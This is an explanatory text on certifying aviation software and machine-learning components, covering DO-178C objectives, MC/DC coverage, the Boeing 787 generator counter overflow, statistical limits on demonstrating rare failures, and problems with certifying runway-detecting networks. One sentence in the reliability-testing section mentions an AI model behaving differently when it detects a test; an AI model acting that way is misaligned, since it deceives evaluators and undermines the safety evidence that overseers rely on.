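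Developers should not fill a gap in coverage by writing a test from the code, because a test that expects whatever the code already does will pass whether the code is right or wrong. If a line never ran during testing, they need to find out why. The testers may have overlooked a requirement, the requirement may never have been written down, or the line may serve no purpose and need to be removed.

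MC/DC can miss faults even when the tests come from the requirements. Suppose the programmer wrote an exclusive "or", which is true when A or B is true but not when both are. All four tests in the table would pass. Only TTT, which is not among them, would expose the fault. A dead sensor might well be marked invalid and stop updating, and the program would keep using it.

MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and cost. Testing every combination of ten independent conditions in a decision takes 1,024 tests, while MC/DC needs as few as 11. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Full coverage of a neural network's code is also weak evidence about its answers, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights.

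### The 787 counter that ran out

On the Boeing 787, a control unit manages each main generator. According to the Federal Register (2015), Boeing found in laboratory testing that a software counter in these units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If the four main units had been switched on together, all four would enter failsafe mode at once, in any phase of flight. The airplane would lose all its alternating-current power, which the FAA said could lead to loss of control.

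The FAA did not publish the counter's design, but the figure fits a common one. A signed 32-bit number can count up to 2,147,483,647. If a program adds one to it every hundredth of a second, the counter runs out after

2,147,483,648 ÷ (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days.

Full structural coverage would not have exposed a fault like this. The instruction that adds one to the counter runs almost as soon as the unit has power, so any short test covers it. A tester could check every other function of the unit for 247 days and see nothing wrong. Having four units did not help, because they all ran the same counter.

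A requirement on how long the unit must run without a restart could have led someone to the fault. Testing it would not have taken eight months, because a tester can start the counter just below its limit. A reviewer could also have found the fault by asking what the program does when the counter is full. DO-178C calls for robustness tests of abnormal conditions as well as tests of normal ones, but someone still has to think of the abnormal conditions to test.

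The FAA considered the risk serious enough to act without first asking for public comment. It ordered operators to switch off the 787's electrical power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. In 2018, the FAA replaced that order with one requiring new software in all six generator control units on each airplane. An airline that had always switched its 787s off every few months would never have seen the fault, so its good experience with the generators would have been no evidence that the fault was absent.

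### Tools, including AI tools

Developers use software tools to write, translate and check their code, and a mistake in a tool can put an error into the product or hide one. If developers use a tool to replace or shorten a required step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C requires tool qualification, which is evidence that the tool is reliable enough for that particular use.

Most compilers do not need tool qualification, because testers check the machine code they produce. A program that turns a design model into source code might need it if developers want to skip reviewing that code. A coverage tool cannot insert a bug in the altitude display, but it can wrongly report that the tests covered every decision. The effort qualification takes depends on the damage a tool could do. EASA notes that DO-178C has five qualification levels, based on how developers use the tool and how it could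 affect their work. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the qualification objectives.

EASA (2026) described a similar approach to AI tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation uses an output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

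Suppose a developer uses a language model to write the source-selection routine. Engineers then review the code against the low-level requirement and test it as they would a colleague's code. The model's reliability matters little because the evidence comes from the review and the tests. If the same model also writes the tests, both may reflect the same misreading of the requirement, so passing the tests would not independently verify the code.

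Full verification is harder when the AI tool looks for errors instead of writing code. An engineer can check every suspected error the tool lists, but that does not show whether the tool missed any. The tool is harmless as an extra check on top of the usual review. If developers use it to replace that review, they are relying on it not to miss errors, and they would have to qualify it for that use.

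### Proofs in place of some tests

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, covers the use of mathematical proof as evidence. Engineers write a property in a precise notation and prove that a requirement, a design or a program has it. For the altitude display, they might prove that the software never selects the backup sensor while that sensor's data is invalid. For a timer, they might prove that it measures elapsed time correctly at every value of its counter, including the value at which the counter overflows.

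A proof can cover every case, while a test checks only particular ones. But the proof applies only to the property the engineers wrote down, and only if their mathematical description matches the program and the computer it runs on. EASA does not let applicants use DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, by itself. They must explain in their certification plan how they will apply the two together.

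### From objectives to software that is fit for use

DO-178C lists what developers must achieve but rarely explains why achieving it makes software safe. NASA researchers working for the FAA reconstructed the missing argument in a project called Explicate '78. They reported it as an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, began with Level D and added the objectives for Levels C, B and A. In outline, their argument is:

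1. The system requirements given to the software are valid and sufficient for safety, and a separate safety process examines any derived requirements.
2. The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of those system requirements.
3. The finished program is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
4. The planning, verification, control of versions, quality assurance and contact with the authority were good enough to justify confidence in this evidence.
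5. The software therefore performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

The argument depends on the system requirements being right, because DO-178C is meant to ensure only that software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements specify. Correct software is safe only if those requirements include everything needed for safety. Holloway and Graydon point out that following the standard may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. The separate safety process also sets the software level. If it assigns Level D to software that can cause a catastrophe, no step in DO-178C would correct the mistake.

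This premise has failed in practice. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites a collection of computer-related airliner incidents. In most of them, the software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements turned out to be unsafe in some unforeseen situation. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) similarly attributes the 737 MAX crashes to failures in requirements, safety culture and independent verification rather than to coding itself.

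Developers review the high-level requirements for compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability to support the claim that they refine the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon found two weaknesses in this argument. DO-178C does not define accuracy for requirements, so the applicant and the authority must already agree on what it means. Also, none of its objectives directly requires developers to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. In the 787's case, every listed requirement could have been correct and every test could have passed even if a requirement about continuous running was missing.

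Testing against the requirements gives stronger evidence that the finished program does what they specify, because a test shows whether the altitude software switches to the backup. A fault such as the exclusive "or" can still go undetected, but only if the faulty program gives the right answer in every test.

The confidence premise is the hardest to assess. It includes the coverage measurements, the independence requirements and, from Level C up, the low-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon found that every difference between Levels B and A falls under this premise. This fits Rushby and colleagues' theory that extra assurance makes people more confident of the same conclusion.

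It is less clear how much confidence the extra work should add. Holloway and Graydon often could not find a stated reason why a set of objectives was sufficient. They report that the committee behind DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why and even less on which levels they should apply to. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport, that found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. The analysis covers only one aircraft, and an anomaly may be harmless, but the result does not support the idea that the extra work at Level A leaves fewer mistakes.

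Holloway and Graydon judge the argument generally adequate in the abstract, but they think its strength in any one case depends on the actual requirements, reviews and test results. They think this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product, which means a developer cannot get an altitude program approved once and then treat it as proven in every aircraft.

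### The claim that DO-178 software has never caused a crash

Defenders of DO-178C often cite its safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* repeats the claim that investigators have attributed no commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under the standard. In 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, Daniels made a similar claim about DO-178B, that no accident had destroyed an airplane in passenger service because of what investigators called a software failure.

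Whether the claim is true depends on what "software failure" means. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, and two people died. Its software held back the spoilers and thrust reversers until sensors indicated that the airplane was on the ground, which they did late on that landing. The software did what its requirements specified. Warsaw and the two 737 MAX crashes count as software failures if the term covers any software behaviour that helps to cause a crash, but not if it covers only departures from requirements. Under the broader definition, the claim is false.

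Counting only departures from requirements as software failures is reasonable for judging DO-178C, because the standard is meant to make software match its requirements. By that measure, the accident record is good evidence that certified software seldom fails in a way that destroys an airplane. But a mistake in the requirements can endanger passengers as much as a mistake in the code, and the record doesn't support the broader claim that airliner software has never contributed to a fatal accident.

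Even on the narrow meaning, the absence of crashes does not mean the software had no serious faults. The 787's generator software had one, and so did the 737NG's displays. In 2005, a unit that supplies speed and attitude data caused a Boeing 777 to pitch up suddenly near Perth, Australia. Investigators found a software error that had let the unit use an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The invented altitude program had a similar error, because it ignored whether the backup was valid. Daniels notes that the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. He worries that airplanes may have depended on pilots stepping in like this more than people realise, and that crews may be getting worse at it.

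The record also cannot show which parts of the standard produced it. Daniels quotes Rushby's view that DO-178B works partly because its rules are sound and developers follow them carefully, but perhaps also because of the industry's experience, caution and safety culture. An inexperienced company could meet the same objectives without that caution or safety culture. Daniels adds that if nobody knows why the standard works, a company trying to cut costs could drop something that matters. He proposed having separate teams verify the same piece of existing open-source software to different levels, then counting the defects found at each level.

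## How much testing can show about very rare failures

Daniels wanted to count the mistakes that verification leaves in a program. A certifier could also run the finished system for a long time and, if it doesn't fail, use probability theory to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The same method works for a relay, a hand-written program or a trained network.

### The limit after a run without failures

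Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT).

If λ is high, a run without failures is unlikely. A tester can therefore choose a small probability α and reject every rate at which the chance of a clean run is below α. The highest remaining rate is the one at which e^(−λT) = α, which gives

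λ = −ln(α) ÷ T.

After T hours without a failure, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is at most −ln(α)/T per hour. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the limit is about 3/T.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure condition | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 3 hours |
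| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 342 years |

A well-funded company could run the test for a major failure condition, but nobody could run the one for a catastrophic condition. That test would take 3 billion hours if the system never failed, and about 4.7 billion if it failed once.

Shorter tests give very little evidence about such low rates. A 10,000-hour test of one unit would take more than a year. Yet a system that fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures, would still pass that test 90% of the time.

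The 95% describes the test and means that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing. The probability that this particular system meets the limit also depends on what the tester knew about it beforehand.

### Counting uses instead of hours

For a network that judges separate images or approaches, the tester counts uses. If the network fails on each use with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3 ÷ n when n is large. If a runway-finding network makes no errors on 10,000 unseen photographs, its error rate is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Engineers who wanted to reason from the training photographs instead would need a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data.

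An error rate per image can look much better than the hourly rate it implies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets out the conversion. A network that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.03% would mean about 11 wrong answers an hour. If any wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an error rate below 10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. A real system might ignore a single inconsistent result, but its developers would then need to know how often errors persist over several images.

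### Two arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether fixing bugs during the test could shorten it. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls with each fix and extrapolate the trend, a method called reliability growth modelling. In one experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

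The gains slow down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, a system that fails at the same target rate would fail after about 1.3 years of testing on average. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

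Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the observer's beliefs. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini represented near ignorance with a prior that gives every rate the same weight. After T hours without failure, the weight on each rate becomes T·e^(−λT). The chance of another t hours without failure is the average of e^(−λt) under those weights:

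∫ T·e^(−λT) · e^(−λt) dλ = T ÷ (T + t).

An observer who starts from near ignorance and sees a system run for some time without failure should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore worked backwards, asking what an observer must believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% or more, so the test raised it by at most four percentage points.

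A development method's good record does not easily justify such a strong belief that the next product is fault-free. If the method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance of success on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, below the 99% chance of fault-free software in the example of Rushby and colleagues' argument. A company also rarely knows that its earlier products were fault-free.

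DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the software standard, set no numerical limit on software errors because its committee did not trust the available ways of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that certifiers demand a very low failure probability, cannot prove it, and settle for "some other, insufficient method". They suggested designing the wider system so that it never needs such reliability from software. They gave the example of a UK nuclear industry guideline under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester could support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

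People draw different lessons from this arithmetic, though few dispute it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some engineers had used it to defend DO-178B, arguing that the standard was right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ because nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini still want certifiers to express their confidence as a probability, even if this shows limited grounds for trusting a system before it enters service. They also deny having proposed one numerical limit for all software, because the available evidence differs between systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

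### Three programs and a vote

If a maker cannot show that one program is reliable enough, it might have three teams write separate versions and let the computer follow the majority. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a rate the maker could claim after testing each version only enough to show that it fails once in a million runs.

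As with the two attitude displays, the result depends on assuming that failures are independent. Without that assumption, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose that two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the maker would then claim a rate some 300 times too low. To rule this out, the maker would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same limit.

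In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never share an idea, because some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

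Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure rate of 0.1%. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. The true figure is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. Two runway-finding networks could share hard inputs if snow hides the runway markings that both use.

Separate versions can still be worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. But the maker can't calculate the size of the gain by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

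### What the limit depends on

The failure-free limit holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those in service, the failure rate stays constant, and the tester can reliably recognise a failure.

Ten thousand photographs may not be 10,000 independent trials. At 30 frames a second, they could all come from one approach lasting less than six minutes, all showing the same runway in the same light. A network that handles the first frame will probably handle the others. If the frames come from 20 approaches, it is safer to count them as 20 trials, and 20 clean approaches show only that the failure rate is below about 14% per approach.

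The conditions in the photographs may also differ from those in service. Suppose the network gets all 10,000 right in clear weather, but 2% of its approaches in service are in snow, where it fails 30% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then 0.6%, which is 20 times the limit from the test. Similarly, if an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results would not represent its behavior in service.

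The formula works only if the failure rate stays constant, as the Boeing 787's generator control units show. If Boeing had run 1,000 of them continuously for 247 days, it would have logged 5.9 million hours without seeing the counter overflow. The formula would have put the failure rate below about one in two million hours, yet all 1,000 units would have shut down less than two days later. Similarly, once engineers retrain a network or fix a bug, the earlier test hours belong to a different version, and a bad fix can make the system less safe.

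Testers also need a reliable way to recognise failures. If airlines fly a new attitude display for 300,000 hours and no crew reports a wrong reading, that limits the failure rate to 10⁻⁵ per hour only if crews notice every wrong reading. If they notice one in ten, the limit is 10⁻⁴. Judging a safety monitor can be harder still. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. The tester has to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked, and may get this wrong.

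### Adding what engineers already know

If other evidence suggests that a system is good, testing may need to show less, but it is difficult to use that evidence without building in false confidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a small, defensible part of a prior, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets our design goal". The method then finds the prior least favourable to the claim among all those that fit this statement.

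Let c be the assessor's prior confidence, g the design goal and L the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. For a test of n miles without failure, the least favourable prior puts probability c on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above L. The resulting confidence that the rate is no higher than L is

c·e^(−gn) ÷ [c·e^(−gn) + (1 − c)·e^(−Ln)].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They took L to be the 2013 fatality rate of US drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and set the design goal 100 times lower. Without prior evidence, the standard formula requires 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher than L. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the design goal needs 69 million miles, while one who starts with 10%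 needs 476 million. With a prior of this kind, no amount of testing can support a claim that the cars are better than the design goal.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible level, but it would not do so for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal 100 times lower, the formula still requires about 750 million hours of testing to reach 95% confidence in the limit. That would take 86 years with 1,000 units. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, because the prior already meets the target. The method therefore doesn't remove Littlewood and Strigini's difficulty, but it requires assessors to state how much they rely on evidence from outside the test.

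Earlier experience also loses value when the system changes. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million fatality-free miles whose maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the original needed. The assessor had direct evidence that the first version met its goal, but can judge the second only by comparison with the first.

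Doubt about whether tests are independent can undo the benefit of a long test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for correlated tests by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor is not certain that trials are independent, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as failure-free trials accumulate. An unreliable system can have a very long clean run if conditions happen to stay easy, so a long enough run is stronger evidence of easy conditions than of a reliable system.

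Salako and Muhammad also found that a single failure can permanently destroy the worst-case confidence. Their example is a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each kind of error. Under the least favourable prior, an acceptable monitor may then almost never raise false alarms, so one false alarm is enough to rule out an acceptable monitor, and no number of later successes restores confidence. Recording only that "a failure" happened, without its type, would make the result look better than it should. The assessor can avoid the loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error.

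### Simulating the missing hours

Computers can simulate flights much faster than airplanes can fly them. About 340 simulators, each running at 1,000 times real speed, would produce 3 billion hours in a year. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but that other doubts then matter more. The tester has to trust both the simulated environment and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

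The fault that blanked the 737NG's displays shows how much test results depend on the simulator. If testers had connected the real display software to the real flight management software and selected every runway in the world, they would have found all seven that trigger the fault, perhaps within a day. Tests on a simulator with a simplified model of the display software would have found none of them, even after billions of hours.

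Applicants can check a simulator by recreating real flights in it and comparing the results. This works best for common conditions, because the rare ones that matter most for a limit of 10⁻⁹ appear in the fewest recorded flights. Any remaining doubt about the simulator also limits what it can show. If there is a 1% chance that it leaves out a condition in which the system would fail, running more simulated hours cannot remove that 1%.

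### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box*, a preprint from April 2026, proposes using statistical tests to certify high-risk AI systems under laws such as the EU's AI Act. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations that the system must tolerate. The developer then estimates the system's failure probability by sampling, which does not require access to the network's weights.

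The sampling uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies by adding glare or noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA averages these estimates over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

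Setting δ in advance is a strength, for the same reason that approving a test plan in advance is a strength in aircraft certification. Anyone with access to the system can also repeat the test, including after an update. But the preprint's main example, an automatic braking system for cars, uses aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the method cannot support a claim that the system meets that limit.

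One reason is the number of samples. The preprint calculates the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of δ at confidence 1 − α, it requires

n = −ln(α) ÷ (2δ²).

The preprint says that developers can use the inequality to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but it doesn't give the result, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million samples a second, that would take 73,000 years. The failure-free formula gives only 4.6 billion samples for the same limit, because the sample size grows with 1 ÷ δ rather than 1 ÷ δ².

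The normal curve is also hard to check at very low probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples will almost never include one that extreme. In a test on text cited in the preprint, RoMA estimated 94.44% robustness, and the exact figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

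Even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong quantity, because the method starts only from images that the network classifies correctly and so leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph. It estimates how often a random alteration causes a misclassification, but the preprint compares this directly with a limit per hour. The case study reports no sample size, test images or measured failure rate, so it describes the procedure without testing it.

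The preprint acknowledges several weaknesses, including the risk that sampling misses a small but dangerous set of inputs and the certificate's failure to cover conditions outside the chosen range. The approach is more promising when the limit on failure probability is modest. For a limit of one in 100 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 samples, which a developer could collect. The authority would still have to count the network's errors on both the original and the altered images.

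## Where the software argument fails for a trained network

Testing alone cannot support a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so developers of hand-written software get most of their evidence from its requirements, design and code. For that evidence to support a claim about the finished program, five premises must hold:

1. The requirements define correct behaviour.
2. Every part of the design traces to a requirement.
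3. Code coverage reveals behaviour that the tests missed.
4. Engineers can infer from the tests how the program behaves between the tested points.
5. The installed program does what the design specifies.

One kind of trained network receives images from a camera on the airplane during an approach and reports where the runway's corners are. Its developers train it on marked photographs and freeze its weights before it flies. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the FAA and the company Daedalean studied a visual landing system of this kind, meant as a backup to GPS in light aircraft, and tested it in flight. For such a network, only the last premise of the software argument still largely holds.

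SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) reviewed whether the existing standards for software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. SAE wrote it with EUROCAE, a European standards body, which published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The review concluded that the existing standards were not adequate and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance, according to Warwick in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that the review's concerns included behaviour defined by data, training data with gaps, and unintended behaviour that conventional tests might not find.

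### Writing down what a runway is

Nobody knows how to write a complete rule for recognizing a runway in a camera image, which is a grid of brightness values. An engineer might define a runway as a long, straight, paved strip with white markings, but many roads fit that description and some runways are grass. Snow can hide the markings, and at night the camera may pick up only lights. The engineer can add exceptions, but would still have to express the whole definition in terms of brightness values. If somebody could do that, a programmer could code the rule and there would be no need to train a network.

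Developers can still write requirements about performance. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector at Level C with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. About 30,000 independent approaches without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, by the failure-free formula. But to count failures, somebody has to decide where the runway was in each image. Outside annotators followed precise instructions to mark the full extent of the visible runway edges in this detector's images, and the developers checked a random sample from each batch.

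The annotators' marks therefore partly serve as a requirement, and like requirements they can be wrong. If the instructions lead every annotator to mark the paved overrun before the runway, where airplanes must not land, as part of the runway, the test photographs will contain the same mistake as the training photographs, and a network that reproduces it will pass. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives this reliance on data to specify behaviour as one reason why current standards do not apply directly.

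Some networks avoid the problem because engineers have a trusted algorithm for the same task and can run it to get the right answer for any input. For example, Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, developed a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. No trusted algorithm exists for finding runways in photographs.

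### Weights without requirements

A reviewer could find a leftover laboratory routine in the altitude display by tracing the code, because the routine matched no requirement. Suppose the runway network has ten million weights, and one of them is −0.0173. That weight multiplies some number every time the network processes an image, in sun, rain or darkness. Nobody can name the requirement it serves or tell from its value whether it should be there.

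Collins Aerospace (2023) said in a presentation that layers, neurons, weights and individual lines of code do not represent design choices that engineers can trace to specific requirements. Unwanted behaviour is equally hard to locate. If most of the training airports had a car park beside the runway, the network may have learned to rely on car parks, but the code would contain no separate routine for this that a reviewer could find.

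In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argued that a developer can't avoid the question by treating the weights as a data file, like a table of airport elevations that a program loads at startup. DO-178C would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a small table, but they judged it impossible for a large network.

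### Full coverage from one image

The code that runs a simple network is short. For each neuron, the program multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Apart from the loops, its only decision is whether the total is negative. One photograph produces thousands of totals, some negative and some not, so it can exercise every statement and both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, the same photograph also achieves MC/DC.

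The network would get the same coverage result even if its weights were random and it could not find a runway at all, so the result is no evidence of how well the network works.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for most of the networks tested, a single randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. It proposes replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold. But Bezzecchi and colleagues write that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, which would make full neuron coverage as easy to get as full code coverage if the threshold were low enough. Other researchers have proposed finer measures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes one, modelled on MC/DC, that takes account of how neurons in one layer affect those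 in the next.

These measures can help testers choose more varied images, but they don't reveal gaps in testing the way code coverage does. When a line of ordinary code has not run, developers look for the requirement that should have led to a test. No such requirement exists for a neuron that stayed inactive. Photographs taken in clear weather might also activate every neuron without showing what the network does in snow.

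### Images close to a tested one

Testers don't need to try every altitude on the altitude display. The code handles 10,000 and 10,500 feet with the same instructions, and a reviewer can find the points where its behaviour changes, such as when 0.5 seconds pass without a new value. A few tests on each side of those points support a conclusion about the values in between. This inference sometimes fails for ordinary software too, as it did for the seven runways that blanked the 737NG's displays, but reviewers can at least search the code for special cases.

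In a network, nobody knows in advance where the answers change, and a change too small to see can be enough. An invented detector with a single layer shows why. It adds up the brightness of each pixel, x, times a weight, w:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and reports a runway if the score is positive. Suppose each pixel with a positive weight becomes brighter by a small amount ε, and each pixel with a negative weight becomes darker by ε. The score then rises by

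ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For a million pixels with weights averaging 0.001 in size, the sum in brackets is 1,000. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, one step is about 0.004, and changing every pixel by one step raises the score by about 4. An image that scored −2 now scores +2, and the detector reports a runway in a picture that looks the same to a person. Small changes can also accumulate in larger networks, which have many layers.

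Natural changes to an image are unlikely to shift each pixel in exactly the direction that causes an error, but Pei and colleagues found an error caused by a more ordinary change. A driving network correctly steered left on one image of a road but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. They found this error by giving the same images to several networks trained for the same task and adjusting the images until the networks disagreed. Across all the networks they tested, this method found an average of one input per second that produced an incorrect answer, running on a laptop. Because the method searches for failures, the results do not show how often failures would occur on the road, and the networks date from 2017. The results do show that a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that the network will answer correctly on a very similar one.

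Flight tests, however, give some evidence that a network can handle inputs outside its training data. AVweb reports that Daedalean's system identified runways that were not in its training data as well as ones that were. A network that had only memorised its training images would have failed on the new runways, so the result is evidence that some of what it learned carries over, but it doesn't show how far. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* takes a more cautious approach and requires the training data to include every runway the detector will encounter. The light, weather and angle of approach can still differ from those in the photographs. For some networks, engineers can prove that no change to the input within a given range alters the answer, so they don't have to assume it.

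### Carrying the network into the airplane

Developers train networks on powerful computers, using software unsuitable for an airplane, and then have to reproduce the trained network on a smaller processor. This step can introduce errors, but it is close to ordinary software development because a network with fixed weights is a precise list of calculations. A programmer can implement those calculations, and a tester can compare the outputs with the original network's, without either of them having to specify what counts as a runway.

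*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) defines what it means for the installed network to keep the meaning of the trained one. Exact preservation means that both networks give identical outputs, down to the last bit, for every input in the data set. This is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. To get identical outputs, engineers must therefore specify the number format, the order of every operation, and how the processor carries each one out, as well as the mathematics.

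In approximate preservation, the outputs may differ as long as the installed network still meets every performance limit that the trained one met. Let f be the correct answer, f₁ the trained network's answer and f₂ the installed network's. The errors can at worst add up:

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

If the trained network uses only part of the permitted error, the rest is available for rounding. Valot and colleagues applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. On 4,288 samples, its largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which left about 0.44 for rounding. Other performance measures were stricter, and the strictest left only 0.008.

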